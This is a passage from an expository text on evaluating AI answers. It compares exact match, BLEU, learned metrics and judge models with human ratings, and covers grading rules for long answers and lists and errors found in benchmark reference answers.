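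A learned metric depends on the ratings used to train it. Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on 9,090 human ratings of pairs of short answers. On their test set, BEM agreed with raters on 90% of pairs, compared with 73% for BLEURT, a learned metric developed for translation. BERTScore agreed on 70%, which was worse than token F1. When they made BEM treat the two answers symmetrically, its agreement fell to 85%, which fits their view that equivalence is asymmetric. They trained BEM only on SQuAD answers, which are phrases copied from passages, and in a small experiment it generally accepted answers that added specific details, including details that might be false.

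### The reference's own style

The score also depends on how the reference is worded. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, studied this with 22 systems that translated English news into German for the 2019 round of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign. Human translators tend to follow the order and structure of the source sentence, producing what is often called translationese. A system that does the same will share more n-grams with the reference than one that writes more natural German.

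In one translation study, linguists rewrote the reference translations. They changed little in a first trial on 100 sentences, so the researchers asked them to paraphrase as much as possible, using synonyms and a different sentence structure. In one source headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The standard German reference keeps that order, while one of the paraphrases begins with the churches' problems and ends with the bells.

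BLEU scores against the paraphrases were far lower, around 15 for the best systems instead of 44, but they ranked the systems more as people did. Freitag and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on all pairs, 0 if they agree on as many as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Tau between BLEU and human ratings was 0.72 with the original references and 0.79 with their paraphrases. The improvement was larger among the best systems. Facebook's entry, which people rated highest, ranked sixth of the top seven by BLEU with the original references and first with the paraphrased ones.

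A separate test used three versions of an English-German translation system. The first was trained only on pairs of English and German sentences. The second added a model that rewrote the output to sound more natural (automatic post-editing). The third was also trained on German text that a machine had translated into English (back-translation).

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
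|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the standard reference. It ranked the systems correctly with the paraphrased reference, though the gaps between their scores were only 0.2 points. Freitag and colleagues wondered whether researchers had discarded methods that improved translation because BLEU scores fell.

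The matching n-grams suggest why this happens. In the output of Facebook's system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. The sequences that most often matched the paraphrases did so only three times each, and they were content phrases, such as the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

More references did not solve the problem. BLEU with all four available references had a tau of 0.75, lower than with the single paraphrased reference. Accuracy did not explain the result either, since human raters scored the paraphrases slightly below the translations they were based on (81.8 compared with 85.3). The paraphrases may be harder to rate, because a rater can't check them against the source phrase by phrase.

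### EfficientQA

By 2020 the gap between exact match and human verdicts was also affecting competitions. In EfficientQA, teams built systems to answer questions that people had typed into Google, with limits on how much storage each system could use. Each question had up to five reference answers, and the official score was exact match. The organisers also had human raters judge the leading systems' answers, and *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

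Three people rated each answer. They first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. They then rated the answer definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some interpretation) or definitely incorrect. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two of the three rated it so. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct (kappa 0.71).

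All eight systems did better under human rating. Counting only definitely correct answers, accuracy went up by 18 to 32% in relative terms, or about 6 to 13 percentage points. Because the increases differed, some systems changed places:

| Storage limit | System | Exact match | Definitely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| None | FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% |
| 500 MiB | UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% |
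| 500 MiB | NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% |

NAVER's system lost the 500 MiB track to UCLNLP-FB's by exact match but won it by human rating. Its lead in the human rating was even larger on the unambiguous half of the questions, 49.7% to 42.1%, so ambiguity doesn't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that UCLNLP-FB's answers looked more like reference answers. Its system found the most similar question in a database, which included the competition's development questions, and returned the stored answer, while NAVER's copied phrases from Wikipedia.

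Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for which raters had judged an answer definitely correct although it matched no reference answer. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as a reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". In 20%, the question referred ambiguously to a person, thing or event, and in 14%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, such as a city in place of a state. A better way of comparing texts would help with the first group, but not much with answers that differ in meaning.

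Even human raters disagreed on some questions. All three found "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could mean a player, any person or a team. One rated the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers" definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect.

### Twelve systems on 301 questions

The systems in EfficientQA gave short answers. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise and included a model that wrote sentences. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions drawn at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-Open, which also consists of Google queries. Ten systems searched Wikipedia for passages and either extracted a short answer or wrote one based on them. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT without search, prompted with only the question (zero-shot) or with 64 sample questions and answers as well (few-shot).

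The two human judges were not told which answers were reference answers or which system had written the others. But they had co-written the paper, and a full sentence would have been easy to recognise as InstructGPT's, so the blinding was only partial. They disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers (kappa 0.73), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person settled these disagreements. Kamalloo and colleagues then added all the accepted answers to the reference lists and recomputed each system's accuracy.

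The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for token F1. The bottom row gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the 12 systems and the human ranking.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (few-shot) | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
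| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| InstructGPT (zero-shot) | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
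| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| **Kendall's tau** | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | |

Zero-shot InstructGPT rose from 12.6% to 71.4%, and few-shot InstructGPT went from second last to first. There is very strong evidence that exact match had ranked the few-shot system far too low, but weak evidence that it was the best of the twelve, because it led the next two systems by only eight questions out of 301.

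The low tau for exact match comes mostly from the two InstructGPT entries. Without them, the figures in the table give a tau of about 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for token F1. Word matching ranked systems tolerably well when they all gave short answers, but it failed when some wrote sentences and others didn't. BEM and the two judge models handled the sentences much better, but all three rated zero-shot InstructGPT at least as high as few-shot, partly because they accepted some long answers with unsupported content.

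In all, the human judges accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by the reason for the mismatch:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Same meaning: two forms of a name | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Same meaning: synonyms | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| Same meaning: more elaborate wording | "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions" |
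| Same meaning: reference answer inside a sentence | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
| Same meaning: a few words more or fewer | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Same meaning: punctuation | "s-block" and "s block" |
| Same or nearly the same quantity | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" |
| Less or more specific time | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the US flag got its 50th star |
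| Less or more specific place | "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida", for where a football game takes place |
| List with missing items | Strict nature reserves in the Philippines, of which the reference names six |
| Open-ended question | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| Question in two parts | "between 1881 and 1885" and "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" |
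| Ambiguous question | Two different dates for the next episode of *iZombie*, depending on when someone asks |
| Wrong reference answer | "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where "Mestizos" is correct |

Of the 493 cases, 50.3% were answers with the same meaning as the reference answer. Another 20.6% involved the three kinds of list-style question (missing items, open-ended and two-part), 15.0% involved differences in how specific the answer was, and 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references.

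The other automatic methods accepted many of these 493 answers. BEM rejected 217, InstructGPT as a judge rejected 149, and GPT-4 as a judge rejected 137. They accepted most of the answers that differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail. They did hardly better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong, as one would expect, because the candidate answer then differs from the reference in meaning.

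Many differences in wording are predictable enough to write down in advance. Kamalloo and colleagues also used 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose reference answers are regular expressions, patterns that allow for variations. Seven systems answered them. Leaving aside the two InstructGPT entries, the patterns ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges. The patterns still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, and someone has to write one for each question.

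### Comparisons with human verdicts since 2025

Researchers have since run the same kind of comparison on newer models than InstructGPT and the Wikipedia systems, and for short factual answers the result has hardly changed. In *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), five native speakers of Telugu rated 400 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 for exact match, 0.49 for token F1 and 0.36 for an embedding metric, against 0.86 for Gemini as a judge model. For a question about which regions of India cyclones often hit, the reference answer was "the East coastal regions" and the candidate answer named four states on that coast. The candidate scored 0 on both exact match and token F1.

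Word overlap is even less informative for long, open-ended answers. *EuroExec* (2026) compares six models on business decisions, with experts scoring the answers against a rubric. On 32 questions that also had expert-written answers, BLEU correlated with the experts' scores at 0.27 and ROUGE at 0.37. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all had a BLEU of 3.5 and a ROUGE of 0.41, but the experts scored them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 respectively. Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU, but the experts ranked it third.

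Much of the word overlap between model answers and references is ordinary English. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to questions from Reddit, also paired each model's answers with references for other questions. These mismatched pairs got a single-word BLEU of 16 to 18%, compared with 21 to 23% for the matched pairs. That gap is enough to tell a real answer from a random one, but the five models were within two points of each other, and their order depended on which version of BLEU or ROUGE was used. In conversation, where a good reply can take almost any form, *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) found some negative correlations between automatic metrics and human judgments.

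*BenGER* (2026) is a clear exception. People graded 45 solutions to German legal problems without knowing who or what had written them. Their grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE, but only 0.32 with sentence-embedding similarity. Some agreement with BLEU and ROUGE was to be expected, because the graders' rubric was based on the same reference solution. Longer solutions also tended to get both higher grades and higher BLEU and ROUGE scores, although a weaker correlation remained after the researchers controlled for length. German legal analysis also relies on fixed terms, so a solution that gets the law right may have to use many of the same words as the reference.

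An excellent translation can have a very low BLEU score. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of English translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, three of the models' translations had human quality scores between 95.7 and 97.9 but BLEU scores between 9 and 18. BERTScore had the highest correlation with human scores in that study (0.75), while COMET failed to detect some catastrophic translations. But BERTScore was uninformative for Fongbe, a language of Benin. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), it stayed between 0.83 and 0.88 for three systems that people rated from 1.03 to 2.20. For Hausa, BLEU ranked Claude above GPT-4o, while human raters reversed that order. Because the study tested only three systems per language, this single reversal is weak evidence about BLEU in general.

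The largest comparisons come from WMT, where the older metrics have performed better than these cases suggest. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of automatic methods with human ratings for 16 language pairs. Judge models were best at ranking whole translation systems. But chrF, BERTScore and another embedding metric, YiSi-1, were best at scoring individual passages, ahead of learned metrics that had led in earlier years. The organisers called this result surprising and could not fully explain it.

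By 2026 the best judge models led on passages too, though WMT measured this differently from the year before. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces the results for eight language directions. On passages, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did not see the reference, had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for COMET-22, 0.60 for chrF and 0.50 for BERTScore. The gap was much smaller on a measure of how well each ranks pairs of whole systems, where Gemini scored 0.92 and chrF 0.89. A judge built on an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored lower than chrF on both measures.

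## Long answers that contain the reference answer and more

A model that answers in full sentences usually adds something to the reference answer, such as a polite phrase, a true detail, a false detail or a second possible answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the benchmark that Haas and colleagues later revised. One example question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". The table shows five candidate answers. The first and third come from the paper, and the others are invented. "Contains" tests whether the reference answer occurs anywhere in the candidate.

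| Candidate answer | Exact match | Contains | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Thanks for asking! The player was Wout Weghorst. | No | Yes | Correct |
| Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game | No | Yes | Correct, and the times are right |
| Wout Weghorst, whose two goals won the match for the Netherlands | No | Yes | Right player, but Argentina won on penalties |
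| Wout Weghorst, Virgil van Dijk or Cody Gakpo, I'm not sure which | No | Yes | Doesn't choose an answer |

Neither exact match nor the "contains" test separates good long answers from bad ones, because exact match rejects any answer with extra words and the "contains" test accepts any answer that includes the reference answer. The "contains" test can also match by accident: if the reference answer is "no", then "I don't know" passes because "know" contains "no".

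Thakur and colleagues ran both tests on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions and compared the scores with a human reader's. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Model | Exact match | Contains | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, chat version | 0.25% | 46.25% | 56.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, chat version | 36.25% | 59.5% | 72.25% |
| Llama-2 70B, base version | 63.75% | 68% | 83.75% |
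| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.25% | 70% | 91.5% |

Only one of the 400 answers from the smallest of these models matched a reference exactly. The "contains" test ranked the nine models almost as the human reader did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for exact match. It also scored every model too low, so it must have rejected more correct answers that were worded differently than it accepted wrong answers that contained the reference string. But the prompts asked for answers of a few words, and models that write paragraphs have more room to put a false statement next to the right name.

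### Rules for padding, details and omissions

The guidelines that Thakur and colleagues gave their human readers allow polite padding, and they allow extra information unless it is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the answer. The third candidate about Weghorst therefore passes and the fourth fails. A reader has to know or find out who won the match to apply this rule. Readers who didn't know enough to judge an answer could mark it "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review.

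Thakur and colleagues also tried several prompts on judge models. One prompt had a different rule, which was to consider only the part of the response that answered the question. The fourth candidate passes under that rule, so a human reader and a judge model could disagree about it while both followed their instructions.

The guidelines are strict about answers that leave something out, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" in place of "Edward VI". SimpleQA's more lenient instructions allow an answer to omit what the question already makes clear. "Michelle" is enough for the name of Barack Obama's wife, and "San Francisco" is enough when the reference answer adds "California". The Tudor list might pass by that reasoning, since the house of Tudor had only one King Edward.

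Judge models did not apply the strict rule reliably. Thakur and colleagues labelled the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama-2 model. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the underspecified ones.

### SimpleQA's three grades

A reader who can only choose between "correct" and "incorrect" has to give "I don't know" the same grade as a false answer. In SimpleQA, a judge model assigns one of three grades instead:

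- **Correct:** the candidate fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the candidate contradicts the reference answer in any way, even in a hedged statement.
- **Not attempted:** the candidate doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

"Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is an incorrect answer to the World Cup question because the question has only one answer, so a second name contradicts the first. Advice to look the scorer up online counts as not attempted.

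The judge model's instructions include worked examples that settle cases the definitions leave open. If the question asks for the names of Obama's children, the answer "Malia" is graded "incorrect". An answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child is graded "not attempted". Neither answer directly contradicts "Malia and Sasha", but "Malia" alone implies that there is only one child.

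A hedged answer can still be correct. If the reference answer is "Malia and Sasha", then "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct. An answer that offers "Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" was incorrect under the original instructions, even though one of the three pairs is right. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge model on two, but they did not formally study the judge model's accuracy.

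When Haas and colleagues graded responses repeatedly, one response to the question of who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949 got inconsistent grades. It correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he stayed in office until 27 May 1950, which conflicts with the dates in the question. The revised instructions tell the judge model to grade only the part that directly answers the question, and to ignore everything else unless it contradicts the reference answer. Under their new rule for hedges, a response may mention several possibilities if it eventually settles on one, which the judge model then grades. A response that never settles on one counts as not attempted.

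This change affects scores, because SimpleQA's headline number treats the two grades differently. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n are not attempted, their harmonic mean is:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator of F as an unattempted one. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and 20 of its 60 failures are lists of guesses that don't settle on one. The original rule counts those lists as incorrect, so F is 80/200, or 0.40. The revised rule counts them as unattempted, which raises F to 80/180, or 0.44, for the same answers.

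The formula also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by guessing when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The formula implies an even lower threshold, roughly half the model's current F. A model with an F of 0.40 therefore gains on average from any guess with more than about a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest instead giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for an incorrect one. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct.

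Other researchers have written their own versions of the three grades. *Cortex* (2026), a study of storing information from a model's context in its parameters, uses a short version that counts an answer as incorrect if it "adds a false claim". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a study of how models express confidence, accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference answer and tells the judge model to ignore explanations. The table applies each set of rules literally to the last two candidates about Weghorst.

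| Rules | Right name, false detail | Three names, no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, human readers | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Wei and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect |
| Haas and colleagues | Correct | Not attempted |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect | Probably not attempted |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Correct | Correct |

The last row favors a model that lists many names, since only one of them has to be right. A reported accuracy for long answers is therefore hard to interpret without the grading instructions.

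### What a short reference answer leaves unchecked

If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", a reader with nothing else to consult can check who scored, but not when he scored, whether he started the match or who won. Most statements in a long answer neither agree with the reference nor contradict it. The reader can ignore these statements, judge them from memory or count them as errors. Ignoring them measures only whether the right name is present. Judging them from memory makes the result depend on what the reader happens to know, and counting them as errors penalises true details.

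Matching the reference answer is weaker evidence of correctness for a long answer than for a short one. If the reference is right, an answer equivalent to it is also right, but an answer that contains the reference and ten other statements is not equivalent to it. If each of those ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

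Kamalloo and colleagues counted some of the resulting errors. Their human judges had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers, and 47 of the 86 held unsupported content, meaning statements for which they could find no evidence. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, for example, the model wrote a detailed and confident answer about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. (He won for a film released in 1975, so the question is less clear than it looks.)

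The automatic graders, which saw the reference answers, accepted many of these 47 answers:

| Grader | Accepted, of 47 | Share of all 301 answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT as judge | 30 | 10% |
| BEM | 18 | 6% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 9 | 3% |

The gap between the two judge models suggests that a more capable judge can catch much of this, perhaps by drawing on its own knowledge. The count doesn't separate answers with the right name and a false detail from answers whose main claim was wrong, and it covers only answers that people had rejected. When Kamalloo and colleagues analysed the accepted answers that exact match had missed, they considered only the part of a long answer that mentioned the candidate, so they would not have seen false details elsewhere.

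### Lists

When the reference answer is a list, a partly right answer may omit items or add wrong ones. Token F1 computes precision and recall over words, but both can also be computed over items. Precision is then the share of the candidate's items that are right, and recall is the share of the reference's items that the candidate includes. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses both to grade answers to 9,045 questions whose reference lists come from Wikipedia tables.

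One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for best feature film between 2017 and 2022. The reference list is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. The candidate list has *Wonderlus*, which was only nominated, instead of *Kanarie*, so precision and recall are both 3/4. Another question asks for the Dua Lipa songs nominated for an MTV choreography award between 2017 and 2024, with their years. The reference lists four songs and the candidate lists two, both correct, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4.

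F1, which combines the two figures in the same way as token F1, is 0.75 for the films and 0.67 for the songs. A reader who graded each list as a whole would mark both incorrect, and those grades would not show that one model listed a false winner while the other left out half the answer.

To compute these figures, a program has to decide which items to compare. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran split both lists into items and pair them to maximize total word overlap. A judge model then grades each pair, and any unpaired candidate item counts as wrong. They compare item by item because a judge model given the whole list tends to accept it when most of it looks plausible. On 571 answers that people had also graded, the judge-based F1 correlated at 0.965 with the human F1.

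Extra details inside an item cause the same trouble as in single answers. The judge model's instructions count "Malia Obama" with her birthday as a correct item when the reference is only her name. But they count an item with the right team and years for the American football player Tom Brady as incorrect if it adds his Super Bowl wins, touchdowns and interceptions. The reason given is that the judge model can't validate those additions against the reference, which is also true of the birthday.

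How much such details lower a score can depend on the grader. On the simpler questions, which ask only for names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with extended reasoning, found about the same share of the reference items (44% and 42%). When a program graded them by matching strings, Flash Lite's precision was only 28.5%, compared with 45.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably because Flash Lite put unrequested details under almost every item, and the program counted each detail as another item to find in the reference. The judge model penalized the details less, and gave Flash Lite an F1 of 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 47.1%.

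Precision is also reliable only if the reference list is complete. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked each list for missing items only against its source table, so a model that names a real winner missing from Wikipedia loses points as if it had invented one.

### Paragraphs

An explanation has no fixed list of items that it must contain. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna et al., 2021) examines ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Researchers had scored models on it by ROUGE-L against answers written by Reddit users. Krishna and colleagues compared the models' scores with lower bounds from trivial answers and upper bounds from strong answers, including other human ones. The bounds were very close together, and even the upper bounds were low, so ROUGE-L could not separate valid answers from invalid ones.

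They suspected the cause was that the answers are long and many good ones are possible. A good answer to "What causes traffic?" could explain road capacity, describe how drivers brake, or compare traffic to water in a pipe, and these answers could have few words in common. Reddit users can also read the existing answers before they write and may deliberately take a different angle, so human answers to the same question may overlap less than independent ones would.

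Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was necessary, but the human evaluations of the time had weaknesses too. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) reviews two of them, the one by Krishna and colleagues and the one for OpenAI's WebGPT. Both relied on non-experts and collected only one judgment per item, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. The WebGPT annotators could at least consult a set of evidence documents.

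Another approach is to break the answer into claims and check each one. Take the invented answer "Weghorst came on as a substitute, scored twice and won the match for the Netherlands". It makes three claims:

1. Weghorst came on as a substitute.
2. He scored twice.
3. The Netherlands won.

A reader with a match report can confirm the first two claims and reject the third, so the answer's factual precision is 2/3. With only the short reference answer, the reader could have confirmed only that Weghorst scored. FActScore (2023) similarly checks each claim against a knowledge source, and SAFE (2024) looks for evidence with a search engine.

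Checking the candidate's claims does not reveal what it leaves out, so an answer consisting of one true sentence gets full marks for precision. To measure completeness, a reader has to split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared checking in the two directions. One test used 200 ambiguous questions from ASQA, whose references cover several interpretations. For each question, Zhang gave judge models an exact copy of the reference and an answer with only half of its content. The table shows how often the judges recognised the half answers as only partly supported.

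| What the judge model had to do | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate into claims | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Judge the answer as a whole, with a rubric | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split the reference into claims | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |
| Split both | 80% | 61% | 52% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims did worst for every judge model, because every claim in a half answer can be true. The rubric mentioned completeness but the splitting prompt didn't, so Zhang also tried a splitting prompt that asked for it. On a smaller set of ASQA examples, that prompt was still less accurate than every version of the rubric. On questions where the bad answers were popular misconceptions, splitting did at least as well as the rubric.

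The advantage of splitting the reference depends on treating everything in the reference as required. When Zhang relabelled 60 of the examples by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate beat the rubric for every judge model. Zhang also replaced the copies of the reference with answers that a language model had written to ASQA questions. The judge models that split the reference labelled most of the supposedly complete answers incomplete. Nobody had verified that those answers were complete, so some of these labels may have been right, but a good explanation that takes a different angle from the reference would also be labelled incomplete.

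## Wrong, incomplete and outdated reference answers

Most of the comparisons so far rely on the reference answer being right and complete. It can be wrong or incomplete in four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

**The reference is false.** *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems. The problem describes 28 cookies split equally among 14 bags, along with 86 candies. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The reference answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. A reader who follows it will mark "2" as correct and the true answer, "14", as wrong, so the reference needs to be corrected.

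**The reference is one of several right answers.** This is normal in translation. For *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023), two experienced translators worked on Czech versions of English news until neither could suggest an improvement. Where a sentence allowed it, they still produced two versions, one closer to the English and one closer to the style of Czech news. If the reference list has only one of these versions, a mismatch is weak evidence of an error. Adding answers to the list or checking the candidate answer directly fixes this.

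**Some reference answers were once correct but are now outdated.** "Cleveland", the reference answer to the Ohio question, is an example. An outdated reference can favour an older model over a newer one that gives the current answer. To avoid this, SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers should not change over time, a design rule listed in *HalluLens* (2025). If an answer can change, the question needs a date or the reference needs to be kept up to date.

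**The question is ambiguous.** *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) quotes a conversation about the history of Silesia in which someone asks when Bohemia ruled there and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" Depending on how the question is read, the answer could be Greater Moravia (before Bohemia), the early Polish state (after Bohemia) or the Holy Roman Empire (in the 14th century). In another example, someone asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and the two readings produce different lists. Adding both answers to the reference list would hide the problem, because a person who meant one reading would get the wrong films from the other. It is better to rewrite or drop the question.

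Some questions have no right answer. Vendrow and colleagues found a GSM8K problem that begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A multiple-choice question can also lack a correct option, for example when someone cuts five options down to four and drops the right one. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a study of a widely used test of school and university subjects, has a category for questions with no correct option.

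### What audits have found

The error rate found in an audit depends on which references the auditors checked and what they counted as an error. Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected false references. The table shows some of the results.

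| Benchmark | Questions | Removed as badly written | Reference corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics only | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| All 14 text benchmarks | 3,062 | 310 | 26 |

Bad questions were about twelve times as common as good questions with wrong reference answers. Vendrow and colleagues report an error rate of 5% for GSM8K in their text, but the 26 removals in their table come to nearly 9%. The fifteenth benchmark, VQA v2.0, consists of questions about photographs, and they removed 352 of the 600. One question was whether a baby had socks on, which nobody could tell from the picture.

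Removing the bad questions made the models' real mistakes easier to see. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". They took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee.

Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 SimpleQA questions against sources to look for conflicts, using models with web search and the web pages that the original question writers had cited. They corrected some reference answers and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers. They then removed 44 numerical questions whose sources did not support the reference answer to within 5%. These removals do not give an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole, because Haas and colleagues had already filtered the set to favour questions that leading models failed.

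The removals raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F score from 54.0 to 56.5. Replacing single numbers with accepted ranges, as in the UN Volunteers question, then raised it to 58.4. Much of the improvement therefore came from loosening references that were correct but too exact.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The highest error rates come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, and a question went forward only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organisers then narrowed these down.

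In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

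*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts judged the question, the reference answer and the written explanation separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose between or combined the proposals, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have required specialists, outside sources or assumptions that the question did not state.

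The 1,143 revisions are not a count of false references, since some changed only the explanation. Zhai and colleagues tested models separately on the questions where they had changed the question or the reference answer:

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
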